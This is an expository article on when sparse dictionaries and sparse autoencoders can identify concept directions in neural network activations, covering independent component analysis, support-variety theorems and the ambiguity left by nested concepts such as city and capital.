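# Which directions a sparse dictionary can identify when concepts are correlated or nested

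## Sparse dictionaries, sources and what it means to identify a direction

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, learned from data, that can be combined a few at a time to rebuild each data point. In the study of neural networks, the data points are activations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each piece of input. Researchers train a dictionary on millions or billions of these lists and then interpret its directions as the concepts the network represents, such as cities or legal language.

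That reading is sound only if the data determine those directions uniquely. Statisticians call this the problem of identification. The standard arguments that a dictionary finds the right directions assume that concepts vary more or less independently. In real text, concepts are often correlated, as rain and umbrellas are, or nested, as when every capital is also a city.

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space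 grows exponentially with its dimension. But because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, concepts interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, a reading along either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. The error stays tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

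### The model x = As

The usual model treats an activation as a weighted sum:

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ

Here x is the activation on one input. Each sᵢ is a source, the strength of one concept on that input, and is zero when the concept is absent. Each aᵢ is a source direction, a fixed vector that the source adds to the activation when the source is active. These vectors are the columns of the matrix A. The support of an input is the set of sources active on it. There are usually more sources than dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline's vector would be the sum of directions for tennis, each player, a championship match, England and so on.

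We use a simpler example from here on. Suppose a language model represents the token "Paris" as both a city and a capital. (A token is the unit the model reads, either a word or a piece of one.) The token's activation then contains s_city·a_city + s_capital·a_capital, plus whatever else the model represents about Paris. For "Lyon", the city source is active and the capital source is zero. No token activates the capital source alone, so city is the parent concept and capital is the child.

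An analyst sees only x. Both A and s are unknown, and without further assumptions there are endlessly many ways to fill them in. For any invertible matrix M,

As = (AM⁻¹)(Ms),

so the directions AM⁻¹ with the sources Ms produce exactly the same activations. Some of this freedom is harmless. M may only reorder the sources, or double a source's strength while halving the length of its direction. But M may also mix sources with one another, and then the new directions stand for different things.

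When sources are Gaussian, the data can fail to identify their directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian sources with mean zero and equal variance, and let a₁ and a₂ be their directions, which are perpendicular and of unit length. Each data point is the sum s₁a₁ + s₂a₂. The probability density of a pair of source values depends only on s₁² + s₂², so the cloud of data points is round. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new directions (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2, with sources (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. These produce the same data points, and the new sources are again independent and Gaussian. Any other angle works equally well, so even an infinite sample could not reveal the original axes. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) note in their tutorial, *Independent component analysis*, that such a model can be estimated only up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection.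 The data determine the plane that contains the two directions, but not the directions within it.

### Two ways to make the answer unique

Independent component analysis assumes that the sources are statistically independent and not Gaussian. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined it as a search for the linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the components. A common example is two microphones that each record a different blend of two people's voices. If the two sources are uniform instead of Gaussian, their values fill a square, which mixing turns into a parallelogram with edges along the columns of A. For other distributions, the method relies on the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the directions along which the data look least Gaussian are good candidates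 for single sources.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Principal component analysis, the older method, only makes components uncorrelated. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle note in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that independence, unlike zero correlation, removes the freedom to rotate. Hyvärinen and Oja give an example of two variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. The pair takes the values (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0) equally often, so the correlation is zero, but whenever one variable is nonzero the other is zero.

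This approach has two drawbacks for neural networks. Its basic form needs at least as many dimensions as sources, and it requires the sources to be independent, which "city" and "capital" are not.

Sparse dictionary learning assumes instead that only a few sources are active on any one input. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, traces the model to Olshausen and Field, who proposed it in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual system respond. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well, sparsity favors the one that needs fewer coefficients. Suppose two perpendicular sources are never active together, so that all the data lie on two lines. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees still reconstructs every point, but it needs two coefficients where the original needs one. When more sources are active at a time, inputs with the same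 active sources lie in a common plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and one can find a single direction where different planes intersect.

This works even with more sources than dimensions, and the sources need not be independent. Their supports must vary, though, because two planes can cross along a₁ only if each pairs a₁ with a different direction. According to Levine, the classical theorems determine the dictionary up to relabelling and rescaling when the codes are exactly sparse and their supports are well spread, and network activations depart from both hypotheses because their concepts co-occur. The next section gives the exact conditions, which determine how far activations can depart from these hypotheses before the theorems fail.

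### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning such a dictionary from a network is the sparse autoencoder, itself a small neural network with two layers. Its learned units are latents. The first layer, the encoder, computes an activation for each latent:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

where wᵢ, b and cᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the input as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the squared difference between x and its reconstruction small while keeping few latents active.

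There are two common ways to enforce sparsity. One adds a penalty proportional to L1, the sum of the latents' activations. This method usually holds the decoder directions at unit length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The other, TopK, keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, which limits L0, the number of active latents. A dictionary's width is its total number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations.

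Classical dictionary learning searches for a good combination of directions separately on each input, whereas a sparse autoencoder must find the combination in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues accepted this weaker method partly because it scales better and partly because they worried that a stronger search might recover directions that the network itself cannot access.

Much of the literature calls both sources and latents "features", but a source is part of a hypothesis about how the activations arose, while a latent is learned in training. The question is whether the latents match the sources.

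### What "identified" means, and three ways to fall short

A source direction is identified if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and generate the same data distribution must both contain it, apart from differences in order and scale. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the condition for a whole dictionary as A′ = APD, where P reorders the columns and D rescales them. This definition concerns what unlimited data could determine, regardless of the algorithm used.

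*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses the word in a more practical sense, calling an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and the same latent activations, up to order and sign. This can be measured without knowing the true sources, and agreement is often poor. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their latents. If two runs disagree, they cannot both have found the true directions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs might be wrong in the same way. Disagreement has three quite different possible causes, and measuring it does not show which one is responsible.

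**Several dictionaries may fit equally well.** The rotated Gaussians are one example, and "Paris" is another. If every active source has strength 1, "Lyon" contributes a_city and "Paris" contributes a_city + a_capital. A dictionary with the directions a_city and a_capital reconstructs both perfectly, but so does one with the directions a_city and a_city + a_capital. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where training minimises reconstruction error and there are more latents than sources. The error is close to zero, although the learned directions match none of the true ones. More data of the same kind cannot determine which dictionary is correct. That requires a further assumption, or inputs in which each concept appears without the other.

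**The objective may be lowest at a wrong dictionary.** A sparsity penalty does distinguish between the two dictionaries for "Paris", but it may favour the wrong one, since the second needs only one active latent on that token. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general constraint for the L1 penalty: at an optimum, no latent is active only when another is. A "capital" latent that fires only alongside a "city" latent violates this constraint. The familiar result is absorption, in which the child's latent takes over the parent's direction and the parent's latent is inactive on the child's inputs. Better optimisation does not fix this, because it only brings the dictionary closer to the wrong one.

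**Training may miss the best dictionary.** Tang and colleagues give a small example with two sources and two latents, where the first latent fires for both sources and the second never fires. A perfect solution exists, but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not reduce the error, so training can get stuck there.

Plascencia's experiments suggest that training can also go wrong on a larger scale. They used 256 known directions in 64 dimensions and an L1 penalty. Across 200 training runs the reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no run recovered the full dictionary. For the typical source, the closest decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular), while the threshold for a match was 0.95. Nesting cannot explain this, because the runs with fully independent sources also failed. No run merged a parent with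 its child, although theory predicts that the best dictionary for two nested sources does so. Plascencia adds that this does not prove the optimiser failed to reach the minimum of its objective, because the theory concerns ideal codes and a one-pass encoder may have a different best solution.

The training method matters here. In a much smaller test with 16 independent sources in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues reached an average similarity to the true directions of 0.97 with TopK and 0.63 with the standard penalty. The encoder can also fail even when the dictionary is good. Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data and compared which latents were active on the same input in different runs. The overlap was 0.49 with the autoencoders' own encoders and 0.91 when a classical search algorithm computed the activations from the same dictionaries.

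### Kinds of dependence between concepts

Concepts can be correlated in several ways, with different consequences for identification. On a given input, two sources can both be inactive, both be active, or have only the first or only the second active. The kinds of dependence differ mainly in which of these four cases occur in the data.

| Kind | What the data contain | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
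| Correlated presence | All four combinations, but "both" more or less often than chance | Texts about rain often mention umbrellas |
| Mutual exclusion | Never both | No animal is both a dog and a bird |
| Nesting | Never the child without the parent | Every golden retriever is a dog |
| Exact co-occurrence | Never one without the other | The only tree on a street always appears beside the same sidewalk |
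| Dependence in strength only | All four combinations, as often as chance predicts, but with linked strengths | Reviewers mention food and service independently, but an enthusiastic one praises both more warmly |

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial test set of 16,384 sources. It has both correlations between which sources are present and trees of nested concepts whose siblings never occur together. A child's strength also scales with its parent's, on the reasoning that a strong "golden retriever" should go with a strong "dog".

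Mutual exclusion violates independence, but it still lets each source appear without the other, so a method based on sparsity can see each direction separately. A nested child never appears without its parent, so its direction can't be seen separately in this way. When two sources always co-occur, neither appears alone, and if their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, the data contain only the sum of the two directions and can't show how to divide it. Peng and colleagues make the same point about exactly co-occurring concepts, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. If the strengths vary freely, they provide some information about the separate directions, but the supports provide none.

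The dataset determines the kind of dependence between two sources as much as the concepts do. In ordinary text, "city" and "capital" are nested, because "Lyon" has the city source without the capital source. In embassy reports where nearly every city mentioned is a capital, the two sources would almost always occur together, and a dictionary trained on those reports would have little basis for separating them.

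## How much dependence the identification theorems allow

Dependence between concepts affects independent component analysis and sparse dictionary learning differently. The theorems on component analysis limit how much the average value of one source can depend on another source, while those on sparse dictionaries require that enough different combinations of sources occur. A pair of concepts can violate the first condition and satisfy the second, so the first step in judging a dictionary is to check which theorem, if any, covers its concepts.

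### How cumulants reveal the mixing matrix

Component analysis starts from x = As, where A is a square, invertible matrix, so there are as many sources as dimensions. The usual first step is whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the data variance 1 in every direction. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, whitening makes their directions perpendicular and of unit length. The only remaining unknown is a rotation or reflection. Variances and correlations cannot determine it, because rotating or reflecting whitened data leaves them unchanged.

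Higher-order cumulants can determine the rotation. The cumulants of s are the derivatives of log E(exp(t·s)) at t = 0. For sources with mean zero, the second-order cumulants are the covariances E(sᵢsⱼ) and the third-order ones are the averages E(sᵢsⱼsₖ). A fourth-order cumulant is E(sᵢsⱼsₖsₗ) minus the value that Gaussian sources with the same covariances would give. Each cumulant has one index per factor, so κ₁₁₁ measures the skewness of the first source and κ₁₁₂₂ measures a link between the squares of the first two. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, recall the classical result that all cumulants of a Gaussian vanish beyond the second order. Gaussian sources therefore leave the rotation undetermined.

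When the sources are independent, every cumulant with two different indices is zero. The cumulants of order d of the whitened data then take a simple form:

κ_d(x) = κ_d(s₁)a₁^⊗d + κ_d(s₂)a₂^⊗d + … + κ_d(sₙ)aₙ^⊗d

Here κ_d(sⱼ) is the dth cumulant of source sⱼ, and a^⊗d is the array of all products of d entries of a. At third order, the skewness of the data along a unit vector u is therefore the sum of κ₃(sⱼ)(aⱼ·u)³ over the sources. If there are two sources, each with a third cumulant of 1, the skewness is 1 along either source direction but only 2(1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71 halfway between them, so one can find the sources by turning u until the skewness peaks. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, note that such a decomposition into perpendicular directions is unique when at most one κ_d(sⱼ) is zero.

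### Pairwise mean independence

This method does not need the sources to be fully independent. It can identify a source direction aⱼ because aⱼ is an eigenvector of the cumulant array, which means that multiplying the array by aⱼ in all but one of its slots returns a multiple of aⱼ. This requires only that the cumulants with one index i ≠ j and all others equal to j be zero. With two sources, there are five distinct fourth-order cumulants. Independence makes three of them zero, while the eigenvector condition makes only κ₁₂₂₂ and κ₁₁₁₂ zero and leaves κ₁₁₂₂ unconstrained.

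Ribot and colleagues show that, apart from technical conditions, these cumulants vanish at every order exactly when the sources are pairwise mean independent:

E(sᵢ | sⱼ) = E(sᵢ) for all i ≠ j

Knowing one source may change how widely another varies, but not its average. Under this condition, A is identified up to the order and scale of its columns, provided that the sources are "sufficiently general". With sources scaled to variance 1, either of two tests is enough:

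- At third order, at most one source has κ₃(sᵢ) = 0.
- At fourth order, the values κ₄(sᵢ) are all different.

Being non-Gaussian is no longer sufficient. If two independent sources are uniform on [−1, 1], the data fill a square, and independence identifies the directions of its sides. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, but for any value of one coordinate the other still averages zero, so both sets of axes are pairwise mean independent. This example fails both tests because the third cumulants are all zero and the two fourth cumulants are equal.

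Ribot and colleagues also prove a converse. If the condition fails for one pair in one direction, so that s₁ is mean independent of s₂ but s₂ is not mean independent of s₁, then for generic sources no single cumulant array of order three or higher identifies A. They also give examples of non-generic sources that are exceptions. In one, s₁ is a standard Gaussian and s₂ is (s₁² − 1)/√2. Although s₁ completely determines s₂, the required fourth-order cumulants vanish and the fourth-order array identifies A.

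The proof constructs a competing solution by rotating the two offending sources within their common plane and leaving every other source unchanged, which suggests that the ambiguity is limited to those two. With only two sources, finitely many rotations give a competing solution, whereas with Gaussian sources any angle does.

With three or more sources, the construction needs a further condition that Ribot and colleagues do not state. Rotating sources 1 and 2 by an angle θ creates a new third-order cumulant between the rotated pair and source 3, of size |κ₁₂₃ sin 2θ|. The rotation is a valid alternative only if this cumulant is zero, which requires κ₁₂₃ = 0 unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. The condition holds if the other sources are independent of the pair, and the competing solution then leaves their directions unchanged. If the condition fails, the proof does not establish whether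 a competing solution exists.

### Why "city" and "capital" fail the condition

Suppose that 5% of inputs mention a city and 1% mention a capital, and that each source has strength 1 when present. Every capital is a city, so

E(capital | city) = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 and E(capital | no city) = 0.

The condition requires both to equal the overall average, 0.01. It fails in the other direction too, because the average of the city source is 1 on inputs with a capital and about 0.04 on the rest. The covariance is 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

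0.0095 / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.44.

This violation is worse than the one in the converse theorem, which still assumes uncorrelated sources. When sources are correlated, whitening does not make their directions perpendicular, so a search over rotations cannot find the true answer.

Changing the strengths of a nested parent and child would not make them mean independent if the child's strength is never negative. The child is always zero when its parent is absent, so its average without the parent is zero, while its overall average is positive. For sources that are simply present or absent, pairwise mean independence is no weaker than pairwise independence, because such a source has only two values and its average determines its distribution.

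The condition does cover other kinds of dependence. Mesters and Zwiernik discuss models in which sources share a variance, as stock returns often do. In the simplest version, sᵢ = τηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent with mean zero and τ is a positive random factor common to all sources. On a turbulent day τ is large and every stock moves more. The sources are dependent, because E(s₁²s₂²) equals E(τ⁴) while independence would require E(τ²)² (taking each ηᵢ to have variance 1). Still, a large move in one stock does not predict whether another will rise or fall. Ribot and colleagues show in one line that such sources pass:

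E(sᵢ | sⱼ) = E(τ | sⱼ) E(ηᵢ) = 0.

This argument depends on the signs. If τ were 0 or 1, the sources would be present and absent together, but they would still meet the condition as long as each sign was independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Concepts in a sparse dictionary usually have no such signs. A city source is either zero or positive, so anything that makes a city more likely also tends to raise the source's average. The average stays the same only if the source is weaker when present by exactly enough to offset its being present more often. Subtracting the mean from each source does not help, because it shifts E(sᵢ | sⱼ) and E(sᵢ) by the same amount.

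For most sparse autoencoders there is a more basic obstacle, which is that these results still assume a square A.

### Sparse dictionaries need varied supports

The theorems on sparse dictionaries assume a condition on A and a condition on which supports occur. They do not require independence or a square A.

The condition on A is that its spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, exceeds 2k, where k is the largest number of sources active on any input. Two different sets of strengths then can't produce the same activation, because their difference would give a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out. Hillar and Sommer (2011) note in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that many kinds of random matrix satisfy this condition with high probability once the dimension is at least a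 constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of sources.

When A is known, the spark condition guarantees unique strengths. To make A unique as well, Hillar and Sommer also require enough inputs from every support of size k. For a fixed A that satisfies the spark condition, k + 1 randomly drawn inputs per support suffice with probability one. They also prove a stricter version, which covers every such A at once, in two steps.

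1. *Match the subspaces.* Inputs with the same support S lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by the directions in S. A competing dictionary has a limited number of supports, so with enough inputs from S, at least k of them must share a support in the competing dictionary too. If any k of those inputs are linearly independent, they span the whole space, and the two dictionaries must have this subspace in common.
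2. *Intersect them.* Under the spark condition, two such subspaces intersect exactly in the span of the directions that their supports share. By intersecting subspaces repeatedly, one arrives at single directions.

This argument doesn't depend on how often each support occurs, so concepts may be strongly correlated. But with 100 sources and five active at a time, it requires about 452 million inputs, six for each of about 75 million supports. Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments suggesting that less data is enough in practice.

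When there are no more sources than dimensions, Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, need far fewer inputs. They consider the subspaces spanned by all of the source directions except one. An input lies in the subspace that omits a source exactly when that source is inactive. With r sources and at most k active, the dictionary is unique if each of these r subspaces contains at least

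⌊r(r − 2)/(r − k)⌋ + 1

inputs, any r − 1 of which are linearly independent. (The brackets mean rounding down.) For three sources with at most two active, this means four inputs on each of three planes, no two of them parallel. Cohen and Gillis show that three per plane can fail, using nine points that fit two different dictionaries. This example refuted an earlier theorem that required only r inputs per subspace.

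Identification is also possible without most supports. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) use a restricted family of supports whose intersections isolate individual sources, and their argument tolerates small mismatches between subspaces. For example, if nine sources are arranged in a three-by-three grid and the supports are its rows and columns, each source is the only one shared by its row and its column. This family contains just six of the 84 possible supports of size three.

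### What Peng and colleagues add

These results mostly compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but an analyst rarely knows either in advance. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues covers a wider range. It assumes that the true dictionary has M unit-length directions and that each input has at most K active sources, with no negative strengths. It replaces the spark condition with a quantitative version, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where γ is a positive constant. Competing dictionaries must satisfy the same inequality with their own sparsity in place of K.

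The data must satisfy a condition called K-richness: for every set of K sources, the strengths observed when exactly those sources are active must not fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For instance, if two sources always had strengths in the ratio 2:1 when active together, their strengths would lie on a single line and the condition would fail. Correlated strengths satisfy the condition as long as they are not confined to such subspaces.

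Under these assumptions, the true dictionary is the only one that reproduces the data exactly and meets at least one of three descriptions:

- It has M latents, with at most K active on any input.
- It allows fewer than K active latents, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than M latents and allows fewer than 2K to be active.

A smaller dictionary therefore has to use at least 2K latents on some input. The theorem does not rule out a dictionary with M or more latents in which more than K can be active. Since the true K is unknown, this limits what the theorem can establish about a trained autoencoder. Peng and colleagues treat approximate reconstruction and nested concepts in separate theorems, which a later section on size and sparsity covers.

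### The spark condition is not enough

Some recent work on neural networks relies on the spark condition without requiring varied supports. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) introduce an autoencoder that learns its latents in a fixed order. Their recovery theorem assumes a spark greater than twice the number of active sources, non-negative strengths and an ordering of the sources by frequency. In the proof, they infer from the spark condition alone that any exact sparse reconstruction must use the true directions.

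The two dictionaries for "Paris" and "Lyon" in the previous section show why that inference fails. Both reconstruct the data exactly, and the wrong one never uses more active latents than the right one. If the source directions are perpendicular, both dictionaries also satisfy the spark condition.

The theorem may still be a good guide when supports are varied. Wang and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 100 sources in 80 dimensions, with five sources active on each input. The sources differed in frequency but were not nested. The directions their method learned had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.48 for a standard autoencoder. The 100,000 inputs could cover at most 0.13% of the possible supports, far fewer than Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires.

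*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026), which studies networks trained to classify inputs, has a similar gap. It proves that, when the network has enough dimensions, the part of its activations that affects the classification is a linear function Az of the sources z. Its theorem on sparse recovery shows that, if A is known, z is the only k-sparse solution for those activations. The theorem requires the sources to be sparse and the spark condition to hold, but the sources can be arbitrarily dependent. Zhou and Klindt suggest that this explains why sparse autoencoders can recover the sources. But an autoencoder must also learn A, which requires the supports to vary.

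### Correlation and nesting

Correlation does not necessarily remove any supports. Suppose that "rain" and "umbrella" have the same frequencies as "city" and "capital", 5% and 1%, but that one in a hundred texts about umbrellas does not mention rain. The correlation is then 0.43, almost the same as for "city" and "capital". But one input in 10,000 now has an umbrella without rain, or 100,000 in a billion. If the other concepts in these inputs vary enough, the umbrella direction is identified. The correlation coefficient is therefore not enough to determine whether the support theorems apply.

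Nesting removes the supports that these proofs need to identify the child concept. With five of 100 sources active, about 96% of the supports that include "capital" leave out "city", and none of these can occur. The remaining 4% contain both concepts, so intersecting any number of them still leaves both directions. The data therefore determine the plane that contains a_city and a_capital, but not the capital direction within it. The parent does not have this problem, because "city" occurs without "capital" and with a variety of other concepts.

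Cohen and Gillis's condition fails for the same reason. Inputs without a city cannot contain a capital either, so they span at most r − 2 dimensions of an (r − 1)-dimensional subspace. More data would not add the missing dimension. The next section shows how much freedom this leaves in the child's direction.

The table applies both kinds of condition to the forms of dependence introduced earlier, assuming that strengths are never negative.

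| Kind of dependence | Pairwise mean independence | Variety of supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated presence | Fails, except by exact cancellation | Can hold |
| Mutual exclusion | Fails | Some supports are missing, but the rest can be enough |
| Nesting | Fails | Fails for the child |
| Exact co-occurrence | Fails | Fails for both concepts |
| Dependence in strength only | Fails if one strength predicts the average of the other | Can hold, but not if the strengths keep a fixed ratio |

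Mutual exclusion violates K-richness, since no input contains both a dog and a bird. However, a restricted family of supports like those of Garfinkle and Hillar can still isolate each direction.

These conditions concern the sources, so an analyst cannot check them by looking only at which latents are active. After absorption, for example, the city latent is inactive on "Paris", so the city and Paris latents look mutually exclusive even though the concepts are nested. Labelled text is a better guide because an analyst can count the inputs that contain the supposed child concept without its parent and see how varied the other concepts in those inputs are.

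## What stays undetermined when one concept implies another

A single identity describes how far a child's direction can move within the plane that it shares with its parent's. Let s_p and s_c be the strengths of a parent and its child, and a_p and a_c their directions. Then for any number λ,

s_p a_p + s_c a_c = (s_p + λs_c) a_p + s_c (a_c − λa_p).

The two sides are equal because the terms +λs_c a_p and −λs_c a_p cancel when the right-hand side is multiplied out. The left-hand side is the true model. The right-hand side is an alternative dictionary in which the parent's latent has the correct direction but the activation s_p + λs_c, and the child's latent has the correct activation but the direction a_c − λa_p. Peng and colleagues give this identity for λ ≥ 0. We calculated the worked examples and bounds below ourselves, except where we name a source.

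The algebra works for any two sources, nested or not, but nesting makes the rival dictionary as sparse as the true one. Suppose a text mentions an umbrella without rain. The true dictionary needs one latent, while a rival with λ ≠ 0 needs a second to correct for the part of the rain direction included in its umbrella latent, so sparsity favors the true dictionary. But a capital is always a city, so the true dictionary already needs both latents for every capital, and the rival's correction requires no extra latent.

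### Three dictionaries for "city" and "capital"

Let a_city = (1, 0) and a_capital = (0, 1), and let every active source have strength 1. The activation is then (1, 0) for "Lyon" and (1, 1) for "Paris". Three members of the family are:

| λ | City latent's direction | Capital latent's direction | City and capital activations on "Lyon" | City and capital activations on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
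| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly. At λ = 1 the capital direction points partly away from "city", so the city latent fires twice as strongly on "Paris" to compensate. The dictionary at λ = −1 is the absorbed one from the first section, and the next section explains why a sparsity penalty favours it.

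The capital directions at λ = 1 and λ = −1 are perpendicular. Two analysts could therefore each have an exact dictionary with a latent that fires on all capitals and nothing else, even though the two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of zero.

A sparse autoencoder can represent these dictionaries with its usual one-pass encoder. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) constructs those between λ = 0 and λ = −1 for perpendicular directions and unit strengths, writing δ for −λ. The parent's latent has encoder vector a_p − δa_c and decoder direction a_p, and the child's has encoder vector a_c and decoder direction a_c + δa_p. On an input with both concepts, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. For positive λ, the parent's encoder vector a_p + λa_c also gives exact reconstruction.

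The three dictionaries give different results when used to edit activations. Adding the capital latent's direction to "Lyon" gives (1, 1) at λ = 0, which matches "Paris". At λ = 1 it gives (0, 1), a capital that is not a city, and at λ = −1 it gives (2, 1), a capital with twice the usual city component. The original data contain neither of the last two activations, so the data provide no evidence about which edit is right.

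### What all the exact dictionaries share

Suppose a dictionary has two latents for the pair, reconstructs exactly, and never uses more latents on an input than there are active sources. If the parent sometimes occurs alone, one latent must reconstruct "Lyon" by itself, so it points along a_city. The other latent must supply the rest of "Paris", so it lies in the plane of the two source directions and has a positive component along a_capital. Apart from scale, every such direction has the form a_capital − λa_city, so the identity covers all the alternatives.

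The data determine the parent concept's direction, but not its activations on inputs where the child concept is active. They determine the child's activations up to scale, and therefore which inputs it is active on, but its direction only up to adding a multiple of the parent's direction. So an analyst can trust a latent for capitals to show which inputs mention capitals without trusting its direction.

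Chemists often split measurements of a mixture into the spectrum of each compound and its concentration over time, with no negative values in either. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, report that chemists call this situation "fractional uniqueness" when the data determine a compound's spectrum or its concentration profile, but not both. They also prove that a factorization cannot be fully unique if the support of one column contains the support of another. The proof subtracts a small multiple ε of the contained column from the column with the larger support and compensates in the other factor, which is the identity above with λ = −ε. They report that researchers have rediscovered this condition several times.

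Although λ is unknown, the part of the child's direction that is perpendicular to the parent's is fixed up to scale. It is (0, 1) in all three dictionaries above. One can therefore compare a child's latent across two training runs by first removing the parent's component from both directions. Assuming that parent and child directions are perpendicular would determine λ, but one cannot test that assumption from the data, because every member of the family fits equally well.

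Trained dictionaries differ in λ. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and expressed the directions in small dictionaries as weighted sums of those in their largest one, which had 131,072 latents. In a dictionary of width 2,048, the direction for the prefix "ab" was 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, which corresponds to λ ≈ −0.42 relative to the largest dictionary. However, the largest dictionary's own "ab" direction may differ from the true one by another multiple of "a", so it is not a neutral reference.

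### Chains of concepts

A concept with several ancestors has more freedom. Suppose every capital is a city and every city is a place. For any three numbers λ, μ and ν, the directions

- a_place,
- a_city − νa_place,
- a_capital − λa_city − μa_place

reconstruct the data exactly with the activations

- s_place + νs_city + (νλ + μ)s_capital,
- s_city + λs_capital,
- s_capital.

The data determine a_place if some places are not cities. They determine a_city only up to adding a multiple of a_place, and a_capital only up to adding a combination of a_place and a_city. If all strengths are 1 and λ = μ = ν = −1, the three directions become "place", "city plus place" and "capital plus city plus place". "Everest", "Lyon" and "Paris" then each need only one latent, and no latent fires on all three places.

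A chain of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, one for each pair of an ancestor and a descendant. Trees and structures where concepts have several parents also have one free number per such pair. In their largest dictionary for one embedding model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of latents that behave like parent and child, including those in the lineage "Food", "Potatoes", "Hash browns / rosti". If these latents reflect nested sources, each pair has its own undetermined λ.

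Intersecting supports, as in the previous section, also isolates only the span of a concept and its ancestors. The identity shows that no other argument from exact sparse reconstruction can narrow this down further.

In a chain, the possible changes of dictionary are triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal. They form a group, since combining two changes or undoing one gives another change of the same kind. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) has a similar result for hidden variables that evolve over time. Each variable has a list of the actions or earlier variables that influence it, and two variables can mix only if one list contains the other. The invertible mixings that satisfy this rule form a group. For concepts, the corresponding condition is that one support contains the other, but non-negative activations rule out part of the group, since a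 shift by λ may be allowed when a shift by −λ is not.

### How the strengths limit λ

In a sparse autoencoder, the parent's activation s_p + λs_c cannot be negative. On every input that contains the child, this requires

λ ≥ −s_p/s_c.

The lower limit on λ is therefore the negative of the smallest ratio of parent strength to child strength in the data. The limit is −1 if all strengths are 1, and −2 if the child is always half as strong as its parent.

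This explains why two of the main sources appear to disagree. Chanin and colleagues obtain absorption, which needs a negative λ, while Peng and colleagues allow only λ ≥ 0. The same identity applies to both, but they assume different strengths. Chanin and colleagues set every strength to 1 in their proof. Peng and colleagues let the strengths vary between 0 and 1 with positive density throughout, so some inputs have a strong child and a very weak parent. The smallest ratio is then effectively zero, which rules out every negative λ. Peng and colleagues point to this difference, noting that they allow the child to be stronger than its parent.

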